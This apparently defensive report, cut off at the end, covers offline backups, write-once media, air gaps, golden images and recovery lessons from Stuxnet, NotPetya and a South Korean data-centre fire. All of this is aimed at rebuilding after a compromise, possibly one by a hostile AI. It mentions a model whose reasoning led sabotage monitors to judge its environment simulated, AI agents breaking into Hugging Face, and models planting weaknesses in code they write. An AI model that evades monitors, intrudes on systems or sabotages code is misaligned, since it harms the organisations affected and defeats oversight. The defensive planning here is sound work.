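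Since the evidence doesn't settle the date, a custodian starting in October 2026 would do well to hold copies from before and after the doubtful period. One could predate 2022, such as the 2 February 2020 snapshot of public code in GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. Another could date from late 2025, with new ones added every three months from now on. The age of the two older copies wouldn't rule out human tampering, since the SUNBURST releases date from 2020.

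### Whether to distrust code because an AI wrote it

Programmers increasingly have AI models write code for them, so a rule against all such code would exclude a growing part of new software, and probably many of the repairs to the old flaws that AI models are now finding. The record of human programmers is also a weak argument for the rule, since people wrote the flaws that Mythos Preview found and planted the backdoors in xz and Orion. Carlini and colleagues point out that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both attacking and fixing software, and they expect defenders to benefit most in the long run.

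A better argument for caution is that programs written by the same AI model may not be independent. Suppose two rival companies use the same model to write their own versions of a program. The two versions look independent, but a hostile model could have put a weakness into both. A human intruder would have had to join both companies to do the same. It would be sensible for an archive to treat everything a model has written as the work of a single author, even when different people are credited with it.

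Code review is worth little if the model that wrote the code also does the review. Using a different model helps, but may not be enough if the reviewer relies on the first model's explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

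AI authorship alone is therefore not a good reason to reject code, but the archive's record for each item should also list any model that wrote it and anyone who reviewed it without that model's help. Many projects keep no such records, and readers often can't tell from the code alone whether a person or a model wrote it. For code without these records, an early date is the only simple assurance that no AI helped write it.

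## Backups an intruder cannot alter or reach

Making a copy before an intrusion helps only if nobody changes the copy afterwards. If a copy made in 2023 sits on a disk plugged into an office network, an intruder in 2026 could alter it and leave its date unchanged. Storage companies sell several kinds of protection against this, but often use the terms for them loosely.

A backup is *immutable* if nobody can change or delete it, either until a set date or ever. A system has an *air gap* if it has no network connection to any other system. An *offline* copy is on a medium that is disconnected and unpowered except when somebody uses it. An *off-site* copy is in a different place from the original.

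A backup can be off-site, offline or air-gapped without being all three. A backup in a cloud data centre is off-site, but it is connected to the internet. A portable disk in a desk drawer is offline, but an office fire would destroy it. A computer in a locked room with no network is air-gapped, but it is running, so anyone who sits down at it can change its files.

| Property | What enforces it | Who can still override it |
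|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Usually software or firmware; on write-once discs, a permanent change in the material | Whoever controls the software or firmware; on a disc, anyone can destroy the data but not restore the blank surface |
| Air-gapped | The absence of cables and radio links | Anyone who connects a cable or carries in a disk |
| Offline | The absence of power and of any connection | Anyone who gets hold of the medium, and any intruder in the machine it is plugged into |
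| Off-site | Distance | Anyone with the right password, if the copy is connected |

An offline copy is most exposed when people need it. A technician in a hurry may plug the only good disk into a machine that the intruder still controls, and the intruder can then erase the disk. Forensic investigators avoid this with a *write blocker*, a small device between the disk and the computer that lets the computer read the disk but not write to it.

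### Write-once media and retention locks

When a drive writes to a recordable disc, its laser marks spots in the recording layer. A drive can add more marks later, but it cannot erase existing ones. An intruder could therefore ruin the data, but would find it very hard to turn a clean program on the disc into a working one with a backdoor.

Write-once tape is weaker in this respect. The drive could physically overwrite the tape, but its firmware blocks this when a chip in the cartridge identifies the tape as write-once. An intruder who replaced the firmware might get around the block.

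Cloud companies offer *retention locks*, which stop customers from deleting a file before a chosen date. In Amazon's *governance mode*, an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early. In its *compliance mode*, not even the account owner can delete the file or shorten the lock, although closing the account will eventually delete the data. Many customers prefer a lock they can override, because locking the wrong folder for ten years in compliance mode means paying for ten years of storage.

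Compliance mode is a strong defence against a thief who has the customer's passwords. But the lock is a program on Amazon's computers, so it does not restrain anyone who controls those computers. A hostile AI that had altered machines worldwide might control Amazon's too. A file is also protected only until its lock expires, so an intruder can wait out a one-year lock.

Sales material often blurs the difference between locks with an override and locks without one. IBM says attackers cannot alter immutable backups "even with administrative access", which is true only of locks without an override. Barnett, in *Cyber Recovery Is Slipping*, warns that many products only appear immutable, because administrators can still reach the data or because the protection starts after a delay.

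Barnett works for Object First, which sells immutable storage and paid the analyst firm Omdia for a survey about it. According to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware*, Omdia questioned 700 IT decision-makers in the United States and Europe in February and March 2026. StorageNewsletter's *Object First-Sponsored Omdia Research* (2026) reports that Omdia defined immutability to mean that nobody can modify or delete the data, not even the most privileged administrator or an attacker who has every IT secret. Of those surveyed, 93% considered such storage critical and 16% said they had it. Object First has a commercial interest in a large gap, and respondents may not know how their storage works. 89% said they would not accept a vendor's claim of immutability without an independent check, which seems wise.

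### The 3-2-1 rule and the fire in Daejeon

The most common advice on backups is the *3-2-1 rule*, which the photographer Peter Krogh popularised in the 2000s. It calls for three copies of anything important, including the working copy, on two kinds of media, with one copy off-site.

The three-copy rule relies on the copies failing independently. If each copy has a 5% chance of being lost in a given year and the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if one administrator's password opens all three, an intruder who steals it can delete them together, so the extra copies add little protection.

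Backup companies have since extended the rule to *3-2-1-1-0*. The added 1 is a copy that is offline, air-gapped or immutable, and the 0 stands for no errors in restore tests. The extension is useful, but the "or" means that a company can satisfy it with either a locked file in the cloud or a disc in a safe. The two may protect about equally well against a criminal gang, but the disc is much safer against an intruder who might control the cloud.

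South Korea's government lost a large store of files in a fire at its Daejeon data centre on 26 September 2025 because it had not followed even the original rule. Uptime Institute's *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) explains that an ageing lithium-ion battery started the fire while contractors were removing such batteries from the server floor as a precaution. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire destroyed 96 of the 647 affected systems, and that staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat.

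According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of the 96 South Korean government systems destroyed by fire had backups. The exception was the G-Drive, an internal store that held 858 terabytes of work files, with up to 30 gigabytes for each official. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that the government judged the G-Drive difficult to recover because it had no backup.

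A ministry official blamed the drive's size, but 858 terabytes would fit on 48 tape cartridges of 18 terabytes each, which one person could load into a car. Keeping the tapes up to date would have taken more work because officials changed their files every day, but even a year-old set would have preserved a great deal of the data.

The other systems did not come back quickly either. A later Asia Business Daily article, *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), reports that only 28 of the 647 systems, and none of the 96 destroyed, had a standby server elsewhere that could take over at once. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which uses a higher count of affected services, reports that about 450 of 709 were running again almost four weeks after the fire. A shortage of machines on which to restore the backups probably caused part of the delay, and the shortage would be far worse if every organisation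 in a country needed machines at once.

A second copy in another city, updated over the network, would have preserved the G-Drive's data through the fire, but an intruder with the right password could have deleted both copies in an afternoon.

### How often attackers go for backups

Ransomware gangs attack backups because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. The main figures on how often they succeed come from surveys paid for by security and backup companies, which benefit if the problem looks serious. The answers also depend on what victims noticed and were willing to admit.

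*From Risk to Resilience* (2025), by the backup-software company Veeam, reports on a survey of 1,300 organisations. Attackers had targeted the backup stores of 89% of them, and had modified or deleted 34% of the stores on average. That average could mean that a third of the victims lost all their backups, or that nearly all of the victims lost some. The difference matters because a rebuild needs only one good copy.

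The clearest figure for how often attackers succeed comes from an older survey. In early 2024, the research agency Vanson Bourne questioned 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had been ransomware victims in the previous year. The security company Sophos paid for the survey. Adam reports in *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* that attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in 57% of those attempts, so they reached the backups of about 54% of all victims. The success rate ranged from 30% in IT and telecoms to 79% in energy, oil, gas and utilities. The last figure is worrying because a country would want to restore its power companies before almost anything else.

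Victims whose backups were compromised had a median recovery cost of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for the rest. Adam acknowledges that part of the difference may arise because organisations that fail to protect their backups probably have weak defences elsewhere too.

The 57% figure is more than two years old, and the newest surveys do not update it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on 2,158 victims, gives no rate for attacks on backups, but it reports that 66% of victims whose data was encrypted used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. Omdia, however, found that the share of victims who recovered at least three quarters of their data fell from 57% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. These findings are compatible because a company may use its backups and still recover only half its data. In Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), only 28% of ransomware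 victims said they had recovered everything.

Even if the sponsors' surveys overstate the success rate by a factor of two, ordinary criminals reach the backups of more than a quarter of their victims. They also work quickly, and Veeam notes that two of the three leading gangs in one quarter of 2024 spent less than a day on average inside a network before attacking. A gang that wants payment also has to leave the victim some way of getting the data back. A hostile AI might spend months looking for every copy and would have no reason to leave one intact.

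Adam advises assuming that attackers will find any backup accessible online. Her summary does not separate offline backups from connected ones, so custodians cannot use it to make the comparison that would help them most.

### An experiment with AI agents

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* reports a 2026 experiment that compared two places to keep an agent's backups. The agent ran on a Linux computer under an ordinary user account. The researchers kept its backups either under that account, where the agent could delete them, or under a separate, protected one, where it could not. Only the protected copies survived an attack on the backups.

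The researchers also tested ways of stopping the agent from changing a file. They tried six operations, including overwriting the file, deleting it and replacing it with another. Marking the file read-only blocked overwriting, but the agent could still delete or replace it, even when the file belonged to the system administrator, because the agent controlled the folder the file was in. Three stronger locks blocked all six operations. They also blocked an update that an operator had approved, which is a serious drawback for a working agent but an advantage for an archive, since nobody should be updating an old copy.

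The experiment assumed that the attacker had no administrator rights and that the operating system and backup system were trustworthy. A hostile AI with full control of the computer could remove the locks and enter the protected account. The result supports keeping a backup where the intruder has no authority, but a separate account on the same machine would not be enough against such an AI.

### What an intruder with administrator rights can undo

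An administrator can do almost anything to an organisation's computers from a keyboard, and so can an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. Sophos found that 79% of the attacks in its 2026 survey began with an identity-based approach, such as tricking someone into revealing a password. Among victims whose attackers got in with stolen login details, 97% had some form of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone. Sophos suggests that many had not switched it on everywhere.

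An intruder with a stolen password can override a retention lock in governance mode if the account has permission to do so, and can reach any off-site copy that uses the same login. A lock in compliance mode should hold until it expires. An offline disk is safe because no password can connect it, and an air-gapped computer is safe unless someone in the building helps the intruder.

Retention locks also depend on a clock. If administrators can change the storage device's clock, an intruder can set it to 2040 and the lock will expire at once. Better products keep a separate clock that administrators cannot reset, and cloud providers use their own. A false clock can also harm an offline archive, because custodians choose between copies by their dates. An intruder who sets a clock back before a copy is made can make the copy look three years older. Custodians can avoid this problem by writing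 the date by hand on the disc and in a paper logbook.

Backup software is a good target because it needs permission to read every machine it protects, and usually to write to them as well. In 2024, ransomware gangs exploited a flaw in Veeam's software that let an attacker take over a backup server without a password. In TechTarget's *The Ransomware Reality* (2025), 30% of respondents named backup infrastructure when asked how recent attacks had begun, though they could give more than one answer and the report appears on the website of Cohesity, another backup vendor. An intruder inside the backup program could also make it write useless data to every disc and report success. Using write-once discs and storing them offline and off-site would not prevent this, and the custodians would discover it only if they tried to restore one.

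Encryption adds another weakness. Many organisations encrypt their backups so that a thief cannot read a stolen disk, but they then need the key to restore the data. An intruder who deletes every copy of the key makes the backup useless, and a retention lock on the backup does not necessarily protect the key. If the only copy is on the compromised network, the intruder can make even an offline disk unreadable. A stolen key exposes private records and could help someone with access to the vault replace a disk with a convincing fake.

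A recovery seed can avoid most of this trouble, because much of its content would be public software. Compilers and operating systems do not need to be secret, so the custodians can store them unencrypted and protect them only against changes. The custodians would need to encrypt data such as patient records and the control settings of a water plant, and keep the keys on paper in a different building.

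A backup can also preserve hostile changes, like the vault sealed a day after the xz release. If an intruder alters a program in January, every later backup of that program will contain the change. In TechTarget's survey, 24% of respondents said a recent attack had started with "reinjection" from an old backup, meaning the victim had restored the malicious software along with the data. Gradual changes to records are harder to deal with, because each backup is only slightly worse than the last, so none stands out as the first bad one.

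### Why a "logical air gap" is not an air gap

Several companies sell what they call a *logical air gap*, such as Amazon's "logically air-gapped vault". The backup usually sits in a separate account with its own passwords, or on a network that a program connects for an hour each night and then disconnects. These measures make a criminal's work much harder.

Programs open the connection to a backup and check the password, so an intruder who controls those programs can get through. Custodians could test for an air gap by supposing that someone on another continent had every password and controlled every program. If that person could change the copy without anyone on site touching anything, there is no air gap. A locked file in the cloud fails this test. So does a tape in a robotic library, which looks offline on its shelf but can be loaded into a drive by a software command.

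An intruder cannot reach a tape once somebody takes it out of the tape library and puts it in a cupboard, or a computer once somebody unplugs its network cable and removes its radio hardware. In 2017, a power cut accidentally protected one of the shipping company Maersk's servers from an attack that destroyed its other servers of the same kind.

### How Stuxnet crossed a real air gap

Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its apparent target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the computers that ran the centrifuges had no internet connection. People still had to carry files into the plant, for instance to program the machinery, and Stuxnet could travel on their USB drives.

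One version of Stuxnet used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so opening an infected drive's folder was enough to infect the computer. From there, it spread over the internal network and through the project files that engineers used to program industrial controllers. When it found controllers set up like those at Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

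Several of Stuxnet's features would be just as useful against an archive. Its makers could not count on contacting it inside the plant, so it carried its instructions with it and could work on a disconnected computer, unlike SUNBURST, which needed instructions from outside. It hid its files on the USB drive, so someone who checked the drive on an infected computer would not have seen them. Parts of it also carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

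An archive that takes in a new copy every three months gives an intruder about 32 chances in eight years to get something inside. The damage a bad copy can do depends on whether the archive is a running computer or a shelf of discs. On an air-gapped computer, one infected drive could corrupt everything stored there, including copies that were clean for years. A bad disc on a shelf can affect another disc only if somebody puts both into the same machine, and even then it cannot turn a finished write-once disc into a different working program.

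For old copies, a shelf of write-once discs is safer than an air-gapped server, though slower to use. The custodians should write each new disc on a machine that never handles the old ones. They should read an old disc only on a machine that has not read anything newer, because newer data might cause the machine to show false contents even though the disc is unchanged.

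## Golden images and the full list of what a rebuild needs

An offline archive is useful only if people can turn its contents into working computers. The quickest way to rebuild an ordinary office PC is from a *golden image*, a master copy of a configured system that technicians use to set up identical machines.

To make a golden image, a technician takes a blank computer and installs the operating system from the maker's own media, after checking the hash. The technician then adds patches and the programs staff need, adjusts the settings, and removes anything specific to that machine, such as its name and secret keys. If the keys stayed in, every copy would share them, and someone who broke into one machine could impersonate the rest. An imaging program then copies the whole disk into a single file, often 10 to 30 gigabytes for a Windows PC.

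The technician records the image file's hash, the version and origin of every program in it, the date, and the names of the people who built it. Custodians can store the file on write-once discs and keep a paper copy of the record. To install the image, someone starts a blank computer from a small disc or USB stick that holds the imaging program, copies the image to the computer, and restarts it. The computer creates its own name and keys the first time it starts from the image. Each installation takes perhaps half an hour, and one person can supervise a dozen at once.

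### Images, data backups and installation scripts

An organisation needs both a golden image and a data backup to rebuild. The golden image provides the software needed to run its computers and open its data. It should hold no records, and it can stay the same for months. The data backup holds what the organisation has produced, such as a hospital's patient records, and changes every day.

Some companies use "golden image" more loosely, for a snapshot of a server that has been running for years. Such a snapshot is much riskier to keep, because it includes any changes an intruder had made to the server by then. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues on how Google's engineers recover from attacks, warns that restoring a snapshot also restores any vulnerable software in it. It advises updating golden images and deleting compromised snapshots before the restored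 systems go back online.

An installation script is a list of commands that builds a system from separate packages. It may be only a few hundred lines long, so a reviewer can read all of it, which nobody can do with a 20-gigabyte image. But most scripts download the packages as they run, so in a disconnected room they will stop at the first download. An image needs no network, but it works only on hardware it has drivers for, which are the programs that let an operating system use a device. Custodians would do best to keep the script, every package it calls for and an image built from them. If the image turns out to be bad, they can correct the script and build another.

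The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly advises organisations in its *#StopRansomware Guide* to maintain golden images of critical systems, with the operating system and applications already set up, and to keep the templates for their cloud systems offline. It also advises them to keep spare machines, and to keep source code or installers separately because some images will not install correctly on different hardware. An older CISA alert, *Steps to Safeguard Against Ransomware Attacks* (2019), asked state and local governments to back up their system configurations daily on a separate device and store the backups offline.

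CISA wrote this guidance for crime victims, who can still call their suppliers. The point about different hardware matters even more for a recovery seed, because the clean machines people find after a worldwide compromise may be models that nobody made an image for.

### Maersk's recovery from NotPetya

In 2017 the NotPetya attack left the Danish shipping company Maersk with its data but without most of the systems that used it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. NotPetya was a destructive program disguised as ransomware, and it spread through an update to MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax program. Maersk's office in Ukraine downloaded the update on 22 June. On 26 June an administrator logged in to the infected server, which let NotPetya steal their login details. The next day it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes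 and shut down the company's computer systems worldwide in about an hour. Cranes and gates at 17 port terminals had trouble operating.

Maersk lost 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers to NotPetya, according to Idaho National Laboratory. All 1,200 of its applications became inaccessible and about 1,000 were destroyed, according to Computer Weekly, reporting the account of Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), based on a later talk by Banks, adds that only 8 of the 3,492 PCs in the Copenhagen office still worked. The mainframes, Linux servers and main data storage were unaffected, so Maersk could recover its data from backups. But the index of what was on each backup was on an infected server. The office phones also stopped working because they ran over the same network.

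The worst loss was *Active Directory*, the Microsoft system that stores the accounts and permissions of every user and computer on a Windows network. Without it, staff could not log in to the machines they rebuilt. It runs on servers called *domain controllers*, which constantly copy changes to one another, so losing one does little harm. Maersk had never planned for losing them all at once. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* quotes Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief in 2018: "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with."

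One of Maersk's domain controllers survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* says it was in Ghana and was the only one of 150 to escape. The Ghana version is better known, but Powell and Banks, who ran the recovery, both say the server was in Lagos, Nigeria. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. Banks calls it the "yeast to rebuild the network" and thinks it saved as much as four weeks. Restoring Active Directory still took nine days. Powell says companies should aim to do it in 24 hours, because they can't repair anything else until Active Directory works.

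The Lagos drive was a lucky find, but it was not known-good by the standard an archive needs. The power cut lasted 48 hours, so the server was probably online until at least 25 June, three days after the infected update arrived. NotPetya simply destroyed what it reached, but a more patient intruder could have used those days to add a hidden administrator account. The domain controllers would have copied that account to Lagos, and the jet would have brought it back to headquarters on the drive.

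To replace the PCs, Banks's team made a clean build and trained sales and support staff to install it. They planned to send it on USB sticks but could not find a shop with enough, so they sent the build over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied it to sticks. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's technology staff of 2,000. After a worldwide compromise, those networks would be suspect and those people would be needed at their own companies.

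The shortage of USB sticks would be easy to prevent. Installing 45,000 PCs in ten days means 4,500 a day, so 500 sticks would be enough if people used each one nine times a day.

How long Maersk's recovery took depends on what counts as recovered. In January 2018, ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quoted the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying the company had installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. CIO Dive reports that he said such a job would normally take at least six months and that the company's volume fell by 20% in the meantime. The ten days probably covered a first pass. Deloitte describes checking the security of "all new server builds" and counts just over 1,200 in ten days, less than a third of Snabe's figure. Idaho National Laboratory gives 13 days for the global applications and several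 weeks for everything else. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports that Maersk's chief executive told investors that business was normal after two weeks and that no data was lost. Banks says it took three months to get the business fully back online.

Accounts also differ on whether Maersk bought new machines. Idaho National Laboratory says it replaced them, while SecurityWeek says it reinstalled software on nearly 50,000 devices. Reinstalling seems more likely for most of them, given the time available. It would have been enough, because NotPetya destroyed the contents of disks but did not alter the firmware. If the intruder had also altered the firmware, Maersk could not have trusted those machines even after installing a clean image, and would have needed spare ones.

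Powell concluded that companies should invest in offline backups. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, he adds that they need "a regime to ensure offline backups work".

### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face had a much smaller job after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company removed the intruder's foothold from the affected server clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected passwords and access tokens and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and recommended that users change their tokens.

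Hugging Face was able to limit its rebuild to some of its machines because it believed it knew which ones the agents had reached. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) relays the company's initial finding that there was no evidence of changes to public models, user datasets or the software it supplies to others.

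That was an early finding, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a break-in. Relying on AI agents to read the log is also reasonable only if nobody suspects those agents of working with the intruder. Perry and colleagues say that people who can't tell when an attacker made a change may have to rebuild large parts of their systems from scratch. Maersk's approach was slow and expensive, but it required far fewer judgements about which Windows machines were still clean.

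### Choosing what to restore from

Maersk had only one surviving copy of its directory, but most victims have several backups and must choose which to restore. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, a May 2026 review by Chun Yin Chiu of King's College London, lists trusting the newest backup without checking it as one of nine ways a factory's recovery can fail. Chiu recommends choosing a restore point based on the evidence that it is clean and how well it fits the other restored systems, even if a newer one exists.

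Mismatched backups cause problems because systems refer to one another. If a hospital restores its staff directory from January and its patient records from May, a nurse who joined in March will appear in the records but be unable to log in. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* warns that recovery returns the directory to the last trusted backup, without any users, computers or changes that administrators added later. The people restoring it must also know an administrator's password for every part of the directory. Combining old programs with new records can still be the right choice, as long as somebody has time to repair the mismatches.

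The other failures in Chiu's list include reusing login systems that the intruder controlled, reconnecting factory equipment before checking that it is safe, and forgetting that production depends on suppliers. Chiu wants responders to prevent another failure, "no proof-of-recovery", by keeping a file of evidence for each restored system, including where the backup came from, what tests they ran and what risks remain. An archive's records would show where the backup came from.

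Chiu drew on 797 papers, official guides and incident reports, but worked alone and read many of the papers only in summary. Public reports also over-represent large companies. Chiu says the review does not show how common each failure is, so the list is best used as a checklist.

### From a patient's record down to the firmware

Chiu also recommends starting from a map of what each system depends on, and aiming first for the smallest set of systems that does something useful. The same method can produce an inventory for an archive: start with a task, such as a doctor finding out whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and list everything it depends on.

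The doctor's PC needs an operating system, a program for viewing records and a driver for its network card. The doctor needs the directory to log in. The PC has to reach the records server through switches and routers, which run their own software. It also needs a server that assigns network addresses (Maersk lost its address servers too) and another that translates names into addresses.

The records server runs the hospital's records application, which needs a particular version of a database program. The database needs an operating system, which usually runs inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, so the hospital also needs the program that does the simulating. All of this depends on firmware in the main board, disks and network card. Many servers also contain a small management computer with its own firmware, which can control the server even when the server is switched off.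 If the archive lacks clean firmware for this management computer, an intruder could remain hidden there after the rebuild.

Some dependencies are easy to miss because they normally work unattended. The PC and the server identify each other with *certificates*, digital documents that expire. A certificate from a 2023 copy may be useless by 2026, so the hospital must be able to issue new ones itself. The server room needs cooling and backup power, and industrial controllers often run both. Each controller holds a program written for that building, and an engineer can change it only with the manufacturer's editing software, sometimes only with a specific old version.

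If people must fix a flaw in one of these programs before reconnecting, they also need its source code, the packages it uses and a compiler. Public archives hold much of the open-source material.

The table lists the layers, starting from the hardware. The Debian figure is from the project's August 2025 announcement of Debian 13, which has 69,830 packages. The other sizes are typical values and vary a good deal between products.

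| Layer | Use in the hospital | Rough size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware images | Main boards, disks, network cards, management computers | 16 or 32 MB for a PC's main board | Each model needs its own |
| Drivers | Network cards, displays, printers | 1 to 3 GB for one PC model | Must match both the device and the operating system |
| Operating systems | Ward PCs and servers | 5 to 8 GB for a Windows installer | Activation |
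| Compilers | Repairing open-source programs | About 100 MB for the source code of gcc | Needs an existing compiler to build it |
| Package repositories | Tools and libraries for the servers | 403 GB for Debian 13 | Packages must be of compatible versions |
| Network equipment software | Switches, routers, wireless access points | Up to about 1 GB per model | Makers often restrict downloads to paying customers |
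| Industrial controller programs | Cooling, backup power | Often under 1 MB, plus several GB for the editing software | Only the installer may have a copy |
| Records application and database | Finding and showing the allergy | A few GB | Usually proprietary |
| Configurations and directory | Addresses, permissions, accounts | From a few KB per device to a few GB | Change often and contain secrets |
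| Manuals and staff procedures | Rebuilding, and working on paper meanwhile | A few GB, or several shelves | Go out of date without anyone noticing |

The archive needs little storage space. A hospital with 300 models of equipment and a gigabyte of software for each would need 300 gigabytes, less than Debian alone, and everything on the list would fit on a single 18-terabyte tape. The harder task is finding the 300 files, some of which the manufacturer may no longer offer, and labelling them so that a stranger can identify each one.

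Rebuilding starts with the firmware and follows roughly the reverse of the order in which people traced the dependencies. If an intruder has taken over the server that sets up an organisation's laptops, Perry and colleagues advise repairing that server before any laptop. They suggest installing a fresh operating system on an isolated network and entering the settings by hand, so that none of the attacker's settings come back.

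No rebuild order works when two things each depend on the other. The password for the backup server may be in a password manager that has to be restored from that same backup. Recovery instructions are often on the shared drive being recovered. Perry and colleagues recommend keeping recovery documents where the attacker cannot reach them, for instance on an air-gapped computer, and starting with notecards if necessary. Paper is sensible for anything people need before the first machine starts.

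### Software that is hard to archive

Custodians can keep a copy of a proprietary program, but they cannot easily repair it if the vendor is not operating. The licence may also forbid extra copies. A complete copy can be difficult to get, because many vendors offer a small installer that downloads the real program when somebody runs it, so an archive that holds only the installer lacks most of the software.

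Other programs must contact their vendor before they will run, a step called *activation*. Large organisations can run their own activation server for Windows, which each PC must contact at least once every 180 days. Someone must first activate that server with Microsoft over the internet or by phone. Windows mostly keeps working without activation, but specialised medical and engineering programs are often stricter and may refuse to start. Custodians could ask for a permanent offline licence when they buy a program, since they have much more influence over the vendor before they have paid.

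A cloud-only service is the hardest case because the customer never has a copy of the program. A hospital whose records system runs on the vendor's computers can export the data, but the export is useful only if some other program can read it. A good fallback would be to regularly export each patient's allergies, medicines and diagnoses as simple documents that any PC can open or print. This would not restore the records system, but doctors could still check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. Some hospitals already keep similar summaries on a ward computer for use during outages.

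### Software escrow and its limits

Buyers of proprietary programs can partly protect themselves through *software escrow*. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent, which gives it to the customer if an event named in the contract occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to support the product. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* lists escrow as one way to ensure that source code or installers are available for a rebuild.

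Escrow could have given Orion's customers the clean source code they lacked. The copy would also have been outside SolarWinds' control. But escrow agents increasingly accept and store deposits online, where a hostile AI might reach them.

But a vendor in the middle of a cyberattack is not bankrupt, and may dispute that it has stopped supporting anything. A customer might have to resolve that dispute before it could get the source code and compile it. The contract would have to name a widespread compromise as a reason for release, and say who can declare one if the phones aren't working.

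The deposit may also be incomplete. Vendors sometimes deposit an old version, or leave out a library or build script that the program needs to compile. Escrow agents sell checks that range from listing the files to building the whole program, and only the full build gives much assurance. Even then, the customer needs programmers who can maintain unfamiliar code. A single hospital is unlikely to have them, so it would make more sense for a national health service or a group of hospitals to hold the contract. For cloud services, some agents also store copies of the setup and the login details needed to keep the service running, but those copies usually depend on the same cloud company.

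### A rebuild drill with no network

The best way to find what an inventory lacks is to attempt the rebuild. People can review the list for months and still miss something, because the missing item is usually something that has always been available. For the attempt, a team takes blank machines and a duplicate set of the archive's discs into a room with no network connection, leaving its phones outside. Its task is to look up the allergies of an invented patient.

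The people who wrote the instructions should watch and keep quiet. Whenever the team needs something that isn't in the room, such as a password or a cable, an observer writes it down before anyone fetches it. The organisers can make the drill harder by removing the one employee who understands the database, or supplying a different model of PC from the one used to build the image. They can also set every clock three years ahead to reveal certificates and licences that will expire by then.

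A drill like this could have revealed several of Maersk's problems. A team that began with no domain controllers would have noticed at once that the company had no offline copy of the directory, and would soon have looked for the index to the backups. Timing the drill would have shown whether restoring the directory took one day or nine. A drill in one room would probably not have exposed the shortage of USB sticks, so organisers also need to work out how many machines would need the image and how to deliver it.

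A successful drill shows that the archive is complete enough to use, but the archive could still contain malicious code. The backdoored xz 5.6.0, for example, would have installed normally. The team should therefore wipe the practice machines afterwards and never connect them to anything important.

The rebuild drill needs repeating after any large change to the systems, and at least once with new staff. A first attempt will probably stall within an hour or two, perhaps because the installer has to download a network driver. While the manufacturer's website is still working, someone can add the driver to the archive the same afternoon.

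## Software Heritage and its archive of public source code

Custodians who want open-source programs in a recovery seed need the source code, but the original websites may have closed or changed. The largest public collection belongs to Software Heritage, a non-profit that Roberto Di Cosmo and Stefano Zacchiroli launched in 2016 with the support of Inria, France's national computer science institute. The project aims to collect, preserve and share all publicly available source code. Its founders worried about code disappearing when hosting sites shut down, as Google Code and Gitorious did. They designed the archive for preservation and reference, and rebuilding after a hostile attack would place different demands on it.

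### How the archive collects code

In *Software Heritage*, a talk given in Lyon, Zacchiroli (2026) explains how the archive collects code. Programs called *listers* retrieve lists of projects from sites such as GitHub, GitLab, Debian and PyPI. A scheduler then runs a *loader* for each project. Each loader handles one format, such as that of Git, the most widely used program for tracking changes to code. The loader copies the project's files, along with the history of changes if the site provides one. It skips anything the archive already holds, so a licence text is stored only once even if ten thousand projects include it.

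The crawler can take a long time to return to a project, so anyone can use the Save Code Now service to request a fresh copy of a Git repository.

The archive stores everything in a single graph of about 50 billion objects and a trillion links between them. Files belong to directories, and each directory can belong to many *revisions*, which are recorded states of a project. The same file may appear in thousands of revisions, but the archive stores it once and each revision links to that copy. A *snapshot* records where all of a project's branches and releases pointed when the loader visited.

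### How one identifier covers a whole program

Each object's name is a hash of its own contents, in a format called a SWHID (SoftWare Hash IDentifier). According to the SWHID Working Group, which maintains the specification, it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670:2025, on 23 April 2025. This is the identifier of a small file that prints "Hello, World!":

`swh:1:cnt:c839dea9e8e6f0528b468214348fee8669b305b2`

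The "1" is the version of the scheme, "cnt" means the content of a file, and the other 40 characters are the hash. Anyone who has the file can calculate the hash without asking Software Heritage.

Zacchiroli uses the same file to show how the larger objects get their names. The table gives the start of each identifier.

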